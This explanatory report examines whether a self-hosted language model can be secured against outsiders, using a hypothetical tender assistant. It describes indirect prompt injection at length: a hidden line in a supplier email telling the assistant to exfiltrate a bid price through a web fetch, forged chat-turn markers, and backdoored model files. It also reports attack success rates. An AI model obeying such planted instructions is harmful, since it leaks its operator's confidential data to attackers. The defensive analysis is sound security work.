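# Whether a self-hosted language model is secure against outside attackers, and how an operator could show it

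## What is a self-hosted deployment, and what would it mean for it to be secure?

A self-hosted deployment is a language model, together with the software around it, that an organisation runs on machines it controls. These may be its own servers, a private cloud or a single computer. The usual alternative is to send text over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its computers and returns the answer.

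Self-hosting normally starts from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models or Mistral-7B. The operator is the organisation or person who runs the deployment and is responsible for its security. The operator downloads the parameters, installs a program to run them and connects that program to its own files and mail. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, gives guidance to organisations that run externally developed AI on premises or in a private cloud, especially where the data is valuable and attackers are likely. Security is often the motive for self-hosting. PromptArmor, a security vendor, reports in *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* that more and more organisations are running models locally to reduce their exposure.

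Suppose a firm that bids for construction contracts runs an open-weight model on its own servers as a tender assistant. Only signed-in staff can send it requests. The assistant reads supplier emails and internal files, and it can search files, fetch web pages and send email. One internal file contains the price the firm will offer in its next tender, which a competitor would want to know before the bids close. The operator argues that outsiders cannot attack the assistant, because the model runs in-house and only staff can send it requests.

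Both reasons can be true and the conclusion still false. How that can happen becomes clear from the path of a single request.

### The path of a request

In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) define a language-model system as a set of software components that includes the model and some mix of user interface, programming interfaces, databases, and modules that process input and output. They argue that a security assessment has to cover weaknesses in all of these components.

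The tender assistant has six parts. The model file holds the parameters. The inference server, a program such as vLLM or Ollama, loads that file and answers requests. The application checks who has signed in, builds the text that goes to the model and acts on what comes back. The application uses the document store, which holds the firm's files and archived mail, and the tools, which are file search, web fetching and email. The display is the browser window where staff read the answer.

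Suppose an estimator asks for a summary of the steel supplier's new quote, and whether it changes the bid. The application combines the firm's standing instructions, a description of the tools and the estimator's question into one text, the prompt, and passes it to the inference server. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a mailbox or a file itself. Instead, it can write a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to run it with. According to OpenAI's guide to harmony, the prompt format of its gpt-oss models, the model's output contains a header naming the tool, then the values, then a special marker at which the server stops generating. Ordinary code in the application runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text so far, and starts the model again on the longer text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the word "agent" for software that loops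 in this way.

For the estimator's question, the loop might run four times. One search returns the supplier's email, and another returns the bid file, which contains the secret price. A fetch returns a web page of current steel prices. On the last pass, the model writes a summary, and the browser displays it.

Outsiders wrote two of those three documents. The supplier, or somebody using the supplier's account, wrote the email, and a stranger wrote the web page. The document store is less safe than it looks, because its old quotes, contract annexes and scanned letters also came from outside. *SerenAI* (2026), a paper on a model for legal and compliance work that customers would run on their own premises, recommends placing test attacks in such material, including the metadata. The model file and the server software were also downloaded from outside.

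Information can leave by several routes, including email. Fetching a web page also sends information out, because a web address can contain text and whoever runs the site sees the address requested. Displaying an answer can do the same if it contains an image stored on someone else's server, because the browser may contact that server to load the image. PromptArmor found a vulnerability of this kind in Ollama's chat window, which rendered raw HTML from the model's output, so a manipulated answer could trigger network requests that carried data out.

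### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the firm's instructions and the supplier's email in a single input, a sequence of tokens (word fragments) that it continues. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used library, explains that this is also true of chat models. A template turns the whole conversation into one string, with markers to show where each speaker begins. In one example, the string contains both the operator's instruction to talk like a pirate and the user's question about how many helicopters a human can eat, separated by a few markers.

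The markers identify where each piece of text came from, and OpenAI's harmony format ranks those sources for cases where instructions conflict: system messages first, then the developer's, the user's, the model's own earlier output and, last, the results of tools. The supplier's email arrives as a tool result, so a model that always followed the ranking would ignore any order in the email that contradicted the firm's. But the model learned to follow the ranking in training, and nothing in the format makes the server check that it has done so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because they only predict the next token. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's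 model to approve it for interview.

In the tender assistant example, the hidden line might be white text at the foot of the steel quote, instructing the assistant to look up the current bid price and fetch a web address with the price added to the end. If the model follows the instruction, it outputs an ordinary tool call, which the application runs. Nobody has broken into the server, and only a signed-in employee has made a request. Restricting who can make requests does not give the firm control over who wrote the text those requests pull in.

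NIST separates the two kinds of attack by what the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user and needs "query access", the ability to submit requests. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs only "resource control", the ability to alter a document or page that the model will later take in. The attacker doesn't have to use the application, and the user is often the victim. A login screen can therefore keep outsiders from making direct attacks but not indirect ones. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes attacks stage by stage from the attacker's side, and the attacker's first question is how data they control can get into the model. For the tender assistant, emailing the address on the firm's contact page may be enough.

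### A claim with four blanks

NIST's glossary entry *security* collects definitions from several official documents. One defines security as freedom from conditions that can cause loss of assets with unacceptable consequences. Another defines it as the preservation of confidentiality (no disclosure to people without authorisation), integrity (information stays accurate and complete) and availability (authorised people can use it when they need it). Before either definition can be applied to the tender assistant, somebody has to specify the assets and the consequences that the firm could not accept.

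Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, provides most of the structure that a security claim needs. It defines a threat as an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. One of its examples is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who is paid to remotely copy confidential files from a company network. The standard also covers assumptions about the product's surroundings, including the building, the staff and the network connections. A security claim that follows this pattern specifies the asset, the harm to it (disclosure, wrong or unauthorised action, or loss of service), the attacker and the assumptions.

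The assumptions in a security claim need the most care, because evaluators treat them as true and do not test them. For that reason, Common Criteria permits assumptions only about a product's environment, never about the product's own behaviour. An operator may assume that staff do not write down their passwords, but not that the model will ignore instructions in a supplier's email, because that is the behaviour in question. However, the standard lets an evaluation count a third-party component as part of the environment when no evidence about it is available, on the stated condition that the component works as intended. An operator could treat a downloaded model this way, but the resulting claim would hold only as long as nobody fools the model. *SerenAI* draws a more useful security boundary, which includes the model weights, the customer's documents, the retrieval index, the system prompts,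 the tool permissions, the outputs and the audit logs. It bases assurance on explicit threat scenarios and testable controls, not just on where the model runs.

Filling in the blanks also makes it possible to refute the claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a paper on how to test defences for machine-learning models, gives this as the main reason for writing down a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and the exact guarantee being made. Without a threat model, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. "The tender assistant is secure" has both faults. A critic can refute it by imagining a burglar who steals the server, and the operator can defend it after any real leak by replying that it didn't mean that sort of attack. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) also calls for a description of what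 the claim leaves out, complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the claim covers it.

A clean record cannot replace the missing terms either. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues that a history of zero incidents is hardly evidence that security is under control, because the firm may not have attracted attackers yet or may not have noticed them. The security non-profit OWASP seems to take a similar view of the whole field. Its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, even though relatively few incidents had been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

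### Three outsiders

An outsider is an attacker who has no account on the system and no permission to send requests to the model. Three kinds of attacker fit this description, and their resources differ widely.

The content sender can only put text where the assistant will read it, which requires no technical access. This may be a supplier, a competitor posing as one, or the owner of a web page. Because the model is open-weight, a content sender who learns or guesses which one the firm uses can download a copy and test attacks on it before trying them on the firm.

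A network attacker can connect to the inference server or the application, perhaps because someone configured the server to accept connections from the internet or because the attacker already has access to an office computer. The attacker can then look for flaws in the server's code. If the inference server doesn't authenticate requests, the attacker can also query the model without logging in to the application.

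The supply-chain attacker acts before the operator installs anything. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the components such an attacker can tamper with: models, adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model), tokenizers (which cut text into tokens), inference servers, loading scripts and third-party packages. A malicious adapter can change how a model behaves without altering its main parameters, and a model repository can contain code that runs as soon as the operator loads the model. Fine-tuning the model afterwards may not remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

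With the attackers told apart, the operator can fill in the blanks for the tender assistant.

| Asset | Harm | Attacker | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased tender price | Disclosure to anyone outside the firm before bids close | Content sender | Staff accounts are sound; no outsider can reach the server; the model file and software are free of tampering |
| The firm's outgoing email and its choice of supplier | An email that no employee asked for, or a slanted summary that favours one quote | Content sender | As above; staff often rely on the summary without rereading the quote |
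| The assistant's service in the week of the deadline | Loss of service | Network attacker | The attacker can reach the server but has no staff password; the software is free of tampering |
| Unreleased tender price | Disclosure before bids close | Supply-chain attacker | The firm's administrators are honest; the attacker can alter files only before installation |

The top row can be written as a testable claim: nobody who can only send the firm email or publish web pages can cause the unreleased price to reach anyone outside the firm before bids close. The claim assumes that staff accounts are sound, no outsider can reach the server, and nobody has tampered with the model file or the software. One successful email under those conditions would refute it. An assurance case, the structured argument that ties a security claim to its evidence, has to start from a claim about this precise.

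The firm can tolerate more failures in some rows than in others. Common Criteria allows a threat to be countered by reducing it sufficiently rather than removing it. An occasional slanted summary may be tolerable if staff check the large orders by hand. Leaks of the price are less tolerable, because a single one can lose the firm the tender, and a competitor can keep sending emails until one gets past a defence that stops nineteen in twenty.

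The rows also depend on one another. The claim about the content sender assumes that nobody has reached the server or tampered with the model. If a supply-chain attacker has hidden a trigger phrase in the model file, an ordinary-looking quote containing that phrase can activate it, and the price may leak even though every precaution against hostile emails was sound on its own. An operator who relies on these assumptions therefore has to defend each one as a separate claim.

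## What does running the model in-house protect against?

Running the model on the firm's own servers avoids sending the firm's text to a model provider. When the estimator asks the tender assistant about the steel quote, the prompt contains the supplier's email, the bid file and the secret price. A hosted service would put a copy of all this on another company's computers, where that company's employees, an intruder or a court might gain access to it.

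Advocates of self-hosting usually start with the argument that it keeps data in-house. Jeffrey Morgan runs Ollama, the company behind the inference server of that name. In *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, Morgan (2026) writes that business leaders ask where their data goes, who can see it and how long it is kept. He answers that companies can run open models in their own environment, "so data never leaves". Morgan has a product to promote, but public bodies make the same argument. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (2025), by Emily Lambert, a data scientist at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, warns that public AI tools could expose trade negotiations or businesses' personal data. The department therefore runs open models on an internal platform that is cut off from the public internet and available only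 to authorised users. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) supports open-weight models partly because many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to closed vendors. OpenAI sells hosted models, but its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) also recommends open-weight models as a "secure and flexible way" to use AI where data cannot leave the country.

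### The copy a provider would hold

A recent experiment suggests that the worry about providers is justified. From July to November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique fake secret, such as a web address or a key to an Amazon cloud account, so anyone who used the secret must have seen the prompt. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, secrets leaked from at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys, tried some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. Resellers on one marketplace could also read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features.

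Some of the leaked prompts were sent with a "zero data retention" setting, under which a provider is supposed to store nothing. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, responded by dropping three providers. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model), some only as a precaution, as Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports.

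Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) points out that the experiment does not show that every provider leaks. Moore lists going directly to a first-tier provider as an alternative to self-hosting. A firm with a direct contract is probably much safer than one whose software picks the cheapest reseller.

Legal orders can also override a provider's normal terms. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations and text sent by customers' software, including material it would normally have deleted within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says this duty ended on 26 September 2025, but that the company still stores some data from April to September of that year. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or those with a zero-retention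 agreement, so either arrangement would have protected the tender price from this order.

A carefully chosen contract can provide part of what self-hosting offers, but the customer has to trust the provider to keep its promise, and the Dragos results show that some providers did not. A self-hosting firm does not depend on such a promise, though a judge can still order it to preserve or hand over its own logs.

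### Traffic, logs and a fixed model

Self-hosting also gives the operator controls that a hosted customer lacks. The operator can keep the processing in one country, which PromptArmor counts as a real benefit because it can satisfy laws on where data must stay. The operator can also block all outbound traffic from the inference server, which needs no internet connection to produce text once it has loaded the model file. A hosted service works only if the customer's firewall lets prompts out.

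Running the model in-house can also make logs more complete. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends recording inputs, outputs, errors and "intermediate states". A customer of a hosted model can record its prompts and the answers, but the model's intermediate computations stay on the provider's machines. Some services return log probabilities, which are scores for the tokens the model might have produced next, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did so. An operator who has the model file can record both these scores and the model's internal activity, and search them for signs of an attack. But complete logs of the tender assistant would contain the tender price, which would give attackers a second place to steal it from. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends encrypting logs for this reason.

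Running the model in-house lets the firm fix the model version, which may be the most useful control for showing that a deployment is secure. If the firm spends a month attacking its own assistant, the results describe the model it tested, and a hosted provider can replace that model. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), providers often change models without notice, sometimes by serving a quantized version (one with less precise parameters, which is cheaper to run). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that providers may alter the software, hardware or model behind even a "version-pinned" endpoint, which is supposed to keep serving the same model.

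Customers have trouble noticing such changes, so researchers have invented ways to detect them from outside. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes repeatedly sending prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two next tokens, so that even a small change to the model shows up in its answers. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. Public documents don't help much either. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed documentation from 13 providers and found none that let an outsider fully connect a published safety evaluation to the system in service.

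The provider also decides when to retire a hosted model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. A self-hosting firm can run the same model file for as long as it likes. It can also prove that the file hasn't changed since testing by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one recorded at the time.

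A fixed model misses the updates that providers make to their own models to block newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). An attack that works on it today will still work next year unless the operator changes something else. The system can also change while the model file stays the same. If the operator rewrites the assistant's instructions or adds a tool, old test results may no longer apply, even though the file's hash still matches.

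### Who can type and who can write

Restricting requests to staff is a separate measure from self-hosting, and it is also valuable because strangers look for unprotected models on a large scale. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors internet scanning, recorded someone sending "hi" 32,716 times and "How many states are there in the United States?" 27,778 times. Its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* concludes that the sender was a professional attacker who probably wanted to identify which model was answering without setting off alarms.

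Someone who finds an exposed model can use the owner's hardware for free and may also be able to question the model about the owner's business. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute gives the theoretical example of an attacker who asks a manufacturer's model for the drawings of a particular airplane. If the tender assistant accepted requests from anyone, a competitor could ask it for the price. If it refused, the competitor could read the refusal, reword the question and try again as often as they liked.

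A login requirement stops the competitor from typing questions into the firm's model and learning from the answers which wording comes closest to working. The competitor can still practise on a downloaded copy, but that copy lacks the firm's instructions, tools and documents, so an attack that works on it may not work against the firm.

The protection depends on how well the firm guards its passwords and keys. In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a key in a code repository on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private and specially trained models, some apparently trained on SpaceX or Tesla data. A security company warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

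Even if perfect passwords ensure that only staff can command the assistant, the operator can't conclude that only staff can influence it. That conclusion also requires that staff, or people they have good reason to trust, wrote everything the model reads while it works. A supplier's email, like the steel quote with its hidden line, makes that assumption false.

At the 2025 Black Hat conference, Rich Harang of Nvidia advised designers to assume that attackers can use anything the model can see, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025).

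Even a carefully isolated model can be given text written by outsiders. Lambert says the UK trade department's models have several uses, including analysing large volumes of responses to policy consultations, which outsiders write. A respondent could add a line telling the model to describe opposition to a policy as support. Disconnecting the platform from the internet would make it harder to extract data with such a line, but would not stop the line from distorting the summary.

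PromptArmor classified 20 vulnerabilities that it had found in business AI products between December 2023 and August 2026. Most of them let attackers extract data, and PromptArmor traced none of them to where the model ran. The sample is biased, because a company that looks for flaws in applications would not come across a break-in at a model provider. Still, each of the 20 products could have switched to a local model and kept the same flaw.

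### Work that moves to the operator

A hosted provider does security work that its customers rarely see. A firm that runs the model in-house has to do that work itself. The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners gives an idea of how much work is involved.

Before installing a downloaded model, the operator should inspect it in a separate development area and scan it for malicious code. Self-hosting skips the useful but imperfect checks that cloud providers apply to model files, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025). The operator also has to apply security patches, including those for graphics processors, and require everyone to log in. The login requirement is easy to overlook because many self-hosted AI projects ship with authentication switched off, according to The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026).

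The operator has to limit how much work each user can give the assistant, or a flood of long requests could make it unavailable. Hosted services typically include safety filters, but a self-hosted model has only those its operator installs. For serious incidents, the guidance asks for a way to cut all incoming connections at once and quickly restore the last version known to be good.

All this work takes skilled staff. Entrepreneur's *Should You Run Your Own AI or Pay a Provider?*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, cites an estimate that the staff's pay often exceeds the yearly budget for the processors they manage. A small construction firm may well do this work worse than a large provider would. If so, self-hosting replaces the risk of a breach at the provider with a greater risk of a breach at the firm.

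| Threat | Hosted service | In-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Breach or misuse of prompts at a model provider | Possible; the customer relies on the provider's security and terms | Removed |
| Court order to keep prompts | Can bind the provider, whatever the customer wants | Can bind only the firm, or a cloud company that stores its data |
| Strangers querying the model | Provider checks keys; customer must keep its keys secret | Operator must set up logins and close the network |
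| Instructions planted in emails or web pages | Possible; provider may supply filters | Possible; operator must supply any filters |
| Flaws in the inference server | Provider patches them | Operator patches them |
| Tampered model file | Provider checks the file | Operator checks the file |
| Flood of requests | Provider manages capacity; customer may face a large bill | Operator sets limits on fixed hardware |
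| Unannounced change of model | Possible | Only if someone alters the operator's own system |

Self-hosting also makes it harder for a company to know which systems it has to protect. Palo Alto Networks, which sells tools for finding self-hosted models, points out that any developer can install one on a virtual machine without the security team noticing. Morgan reports that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama installed on desktops. A company may therefore have dozens of self-hosted deployments while its administrator has secured only the official one.

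### Degrees of in-house

People use "in-house" for arrangements that give quite different protection. One extreme is a single computer with no network connection, whose user carries files to it by hand. No provider sees the prompts, and an outsider would need physical access or a tampered file to reach the machine.

A private cloud offers less separation. Lambert's department runs its models, which it calls self-hosted, in a closed network on Amazon's SageMaker service. The department decides who can connect, but Amazon owns the machines. The US CLOUD Act also lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies wherever they store it, including on servers in Europe, according to the Entrepreneur article. An operator who chose self-hosting to keep data under one country's laws would have to check who owns the data centre as well as where it is.

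Other systems are only partly local. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the security company Wiz, reports that 90% of the cloud environments it examined had self-hosted AI software but only 63% had self-hosted models. So at least 27% ran some AI software of their own without running a model. One example is LiteLLM, which passes requests to outside providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and can hold the firm's keys to all of them. Employees who use it connect to a company server, but that server may forward their prompts to an outside provider.

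The tender assistant runs its model locally and sends no prompts to a provider. But its ordinary work includes fetching web pages and sending email, which both involve contacting outside computers, so Morgan's phrase "data never leaves" would be true only of the model.

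## How can an outsider instruct a model they cannot reach?

An outsider can instruct the tender assistant by writing something that it will read later. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and called it indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on Microsoft's Bing Chat that somebody "without a direct interface" could steer a system by placing text where the system was likely to retrieve it. They also noted that an offline model is exposed if it retrieves files that an attacker has tampered with.

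### From an email to a tool call

An outsider can email a steel quote that includes an instruction in white text for the assistant to fetch a web address containing the bid price. The estimator who opens the email sees only prices and delivery dates.

Later, the estimator asks the assistant for a summary. The application retrieves the email and may convert it to plain text to save room in the prompt. The conversion discards the colour, so the white line looks like every other line. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that models followed planted instructions more often when given a web page as plain text than when given its code, which can reveal that a passage was hidden. Part of the difference arose because the code was too long for some models, which then produced nothing usable.

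The application then combines the estimator's request and the supplier's email, which contains its own request, in one prompt. The model's developers trained it on many examples of complying with requests, and later trained it to prioritize the user's requests over anything in a tool result. It often does, but when it fails to, it outputs a search for the bid price, which the application runs like any other search. The model then outputs a call to fetch the web address with the price at the end.

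The model can still write an accurate summary of the quote afterwards, so the estimator has no reason to suspect anything. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of injection attacks led by Microsoft researchers, calls this kind of attack "task preserving".

The planted line doesn't have to look malicious. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with an instruction to send the completed report to the address below. That instruction is just part of the content if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that receives only the document cannot distinguish the two cases.

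### An inherently confusable deputy

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C begins his argument with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Suppose the firm's website has a box for searching suppliers by name, and the website's program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a second command may get the database to run both. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value to look up.

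A prompt has no such separate slot. David C argues that a language model just predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, so training it to favour instructions, or marking which passages are data, only adds that distinction on top.

He therefore prefers another comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. The assistant can open the bid file because the estimator is allowed to. The supplier isn't allowed to, but an email from the supplier can get the assistant to open it. In ordinary software, a programmer can often fix this flaw by having the program check the rights of whoever made each request. That check is hard to apply here because a tool call doesn't record which passage in the prompt led to it.

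David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises operators to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Impossible, or only unsolved?

His conclusion is more cautious than that phrase suggests, since he writes only that injection may never be totally mitigated. A model's output is only a prediction of the next token, but this does not limit what the model can take into account when making it. In principle, a model could learn to predict that an assistant never acts on commands in a tool result.

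Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model can find out who wrote a passage with a simple rule, which is to look back to the last genuine marker and read the label after it. A transformer (the standard design for language models) could do this with only two layers, and real models have dozens. But the models they tested relied on a mixture of cues, including writing style. In ordinary training data the cues almost always agree, so a model can do well in training without learning the reliable rule.

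Developers can also build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. A model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and normally a word gets the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or in an email. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed this by rotating the vectors of data tokens. They turned each pair of numbers (x, y) into (−y, x), so the model receives different numbers for the same word depending on its source. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Injections succeeded less often on average, with the rate falling from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. An operator with the model file could try this, but a customer of a hosted model could not.

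Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models without such built-in separation. They first set a lower limit on the error rate of any method that tells trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal numbers. If both kinds of text are equally common, the limit is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, so any overlap leaves some error. Next, they observe that untrusted text must enter the calculation that produces tool calls, since a model that ignored the email could not summarise it. Finally, an attacker can express the same content in unlimited ways, including other languages and encodings, but training covers only a finite number of them, so good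 behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The last step shows that there is no guarantee, which does not prove that an attack exists. A model may still behave well on wordings it has never met, and in the paper's small test, two open-weight models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques. The theorem also concerns consistency, meaning that the model's decisions about tools and refusals should not change when an attacker rewords the same content. A model could be consistent and still insecure if it obeyed every planted instruction, however it was worded. The theorem does not cover systems in which separate software decides whether a tool may run.

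In another proof, *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that no filter that rewrites prompts before the model receives them can have three properties at once: it leaves safe prompts unchanged, it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, and it makes every prompt safe. Each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold. The filter leaves unchanged every prompt in a series of safe prompts whose scores climb towards the threshold. Because it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it must also leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged, although that prompt is not safe.

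A computer has checked the proof, but it assumes that prompts vary continuously, and real text does not. For finite sets of prompts, the paper proves only that a filter that makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. This does little harm if the difference it removes is the attack. The paper states that its results do not rule out better training, new model designs, blocklists or checks on outputs.

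*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out that false factual claims could mislead an assistant even if it perfectly separated instructions from data. In the paper's example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If the assistant rejects all such claims, it will block genuine refunds, and if it accepts them, anyone can deceive it. The paper therefore argues informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

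The tender firm can partly escape this dilemma. The argument depends on the assistant being unable to verify the claim, but the firm could have it look up approvals in a record that suppliers cannot edit. The firm may also be content to block some legitimate requests. If nobody ever needs the assistant to send the bid price outside the firm before bids close, forbidding this in every case does little harm, even when an email claims that a director has agreed to an exception. A general-purpose assistant could not work under many rules this strict. These arguments therefore show that the firm cannot support its narrow claim about the price merely by pointing out that the model's developers trained it to ignore planted instructions, though they do not prove the claim false.

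### Posing as the user

OpenClaw is an assistant that people host themselves and command through chat messages. Its developers warn in *Prompt injection*, a page of its documentation, that letting only the owner message the assistant does not keep outsiders out, because any untrusted content it reads can carry hostile instructions. They also describe a weakness that mainly affects self-hosted models.

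The weakness lies in the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Each marker has its own reserved number in the model's vocabulary. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is supposed to produce that number only where the application has started a new turn. But many tokenizers produce it wherever the marker's characters appear, including in the middle of an email. The supplier can look up those characters because the publishers of open-weight models also publish their templates. The supplier can then write an email that closes the tool result, opens a system or user turn, and gives an order. The model receives the same numbers as if the application had written that turn.

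According to OpenClaw, this can happen with common inference software, including vLLM, SGLang, TGI and LM Studio, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic clean incoming requests themselves. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight chat models, and all of them turned marker text in a message into the real marker.

OpenClaw keeps a list of known marker strings and deletes them from outside content before the model receives it. This works only for strings on the list, so an operator who switches to a new model has to check that the list covers its markers. Another common remedy is a tokenizer setting that treats marker strings as ordinary text. Yang and colleagues found that markers could still be forged in 56.6% of the tokenizers with this setting on, including 50 of the 59 from Qwen but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The setting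 covers only markers that the model's publisher has declared "special", and publishers often leave out the ones that enclose tool calls and tool results, which is where outside text arrives.

Yang and colleagues propose a more thorough fix. Their tokenizer handles message content with a separate encoder that cannot produce the reserved numbers, so no text in an email can become a real marker, and only the template layer can insert one. This method leaves documents unaltered, whereas deleting markers damages any text that legitimately discusses them. That damage might matter to a software company but probably not to a construction firm.

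How much a repair helps depends on what else the attacker can do. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) planted forged turns in tool results and measured the share of test cases in which the model called the attacker's tool. It then applied a repair that encoded every forged marker as ordinary text, and let the attacker try other spellings, first six fixed alternatives and then the best of more than a hundred candidates.

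| Model | Real markers get through | Markers blocked, six alternative spellings | Markers blocked, wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On three of the four models, blocking the real markers made a large difference until the attacker searched harder for substitutes. The best substitutes on those three were ordinary tokens whose vectors are close to those of the real markers. Anyone who has downloaded the model can calculate which tokens those are.

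Even a crude imitation can work. Edelman and colleagues wrote fake markers that the tokenizer treated as ordinary text and combined them with sentences in the style of a user. In a simple test with everyday tasks such as forwarding an email, more than 95% of the attacks succeeded against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The models included hosted ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so the test measured whether a model mistook the attacker for its user, not whether it would do plainly harmful tasks.

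Blocking real markers is still worthwhile, particularly alongside other defences. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the user's text as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of a plain planted instruction to 4.1%, but a forged user turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time. With the new tokenizer, the forged turn's success rate fell to 50%. The tokenizer stops attackers from producing a real marker, but text that looks like one may still fool the model.

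### Where planted text gets in

Email is the easiest route into the tender assistant, because the attacker can choose who receives the message and when. An instruction in a file can take longer to reach the model. A contract annex that arrived last year may sit in the document store until somebody asks a question that retrieves it, and by then the application may label it as an internal file. Chang and colleagues separate attacks by whether the system trusts the source, because a defence that restricts only untrusted sources will miss an instruction in a trusted one.

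On the web, the attacker has to get the assistant to visit the page that contains the instruction. Greshake and colleagues suggest using the techniques that marketers use to raise a page in search results. They also describe two-stage attacks, in which a short instruction on one page tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. If the model accepts images, the instruction can be in a picture, and they built an example of this. For a construction firm, the picture could be a scanned letter or a site drawing.

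Tool results can contain text from any of these places, as well as search listings and error logs. OpenClaw advises treating automatic notifications as untrusted even when they come from the operator's own systems, because those systems may be passing on an outsider's words. An employee who pastes a passage from a website into a question may also paste in a hidden instruction, which the model then receives as part of the user's turn.

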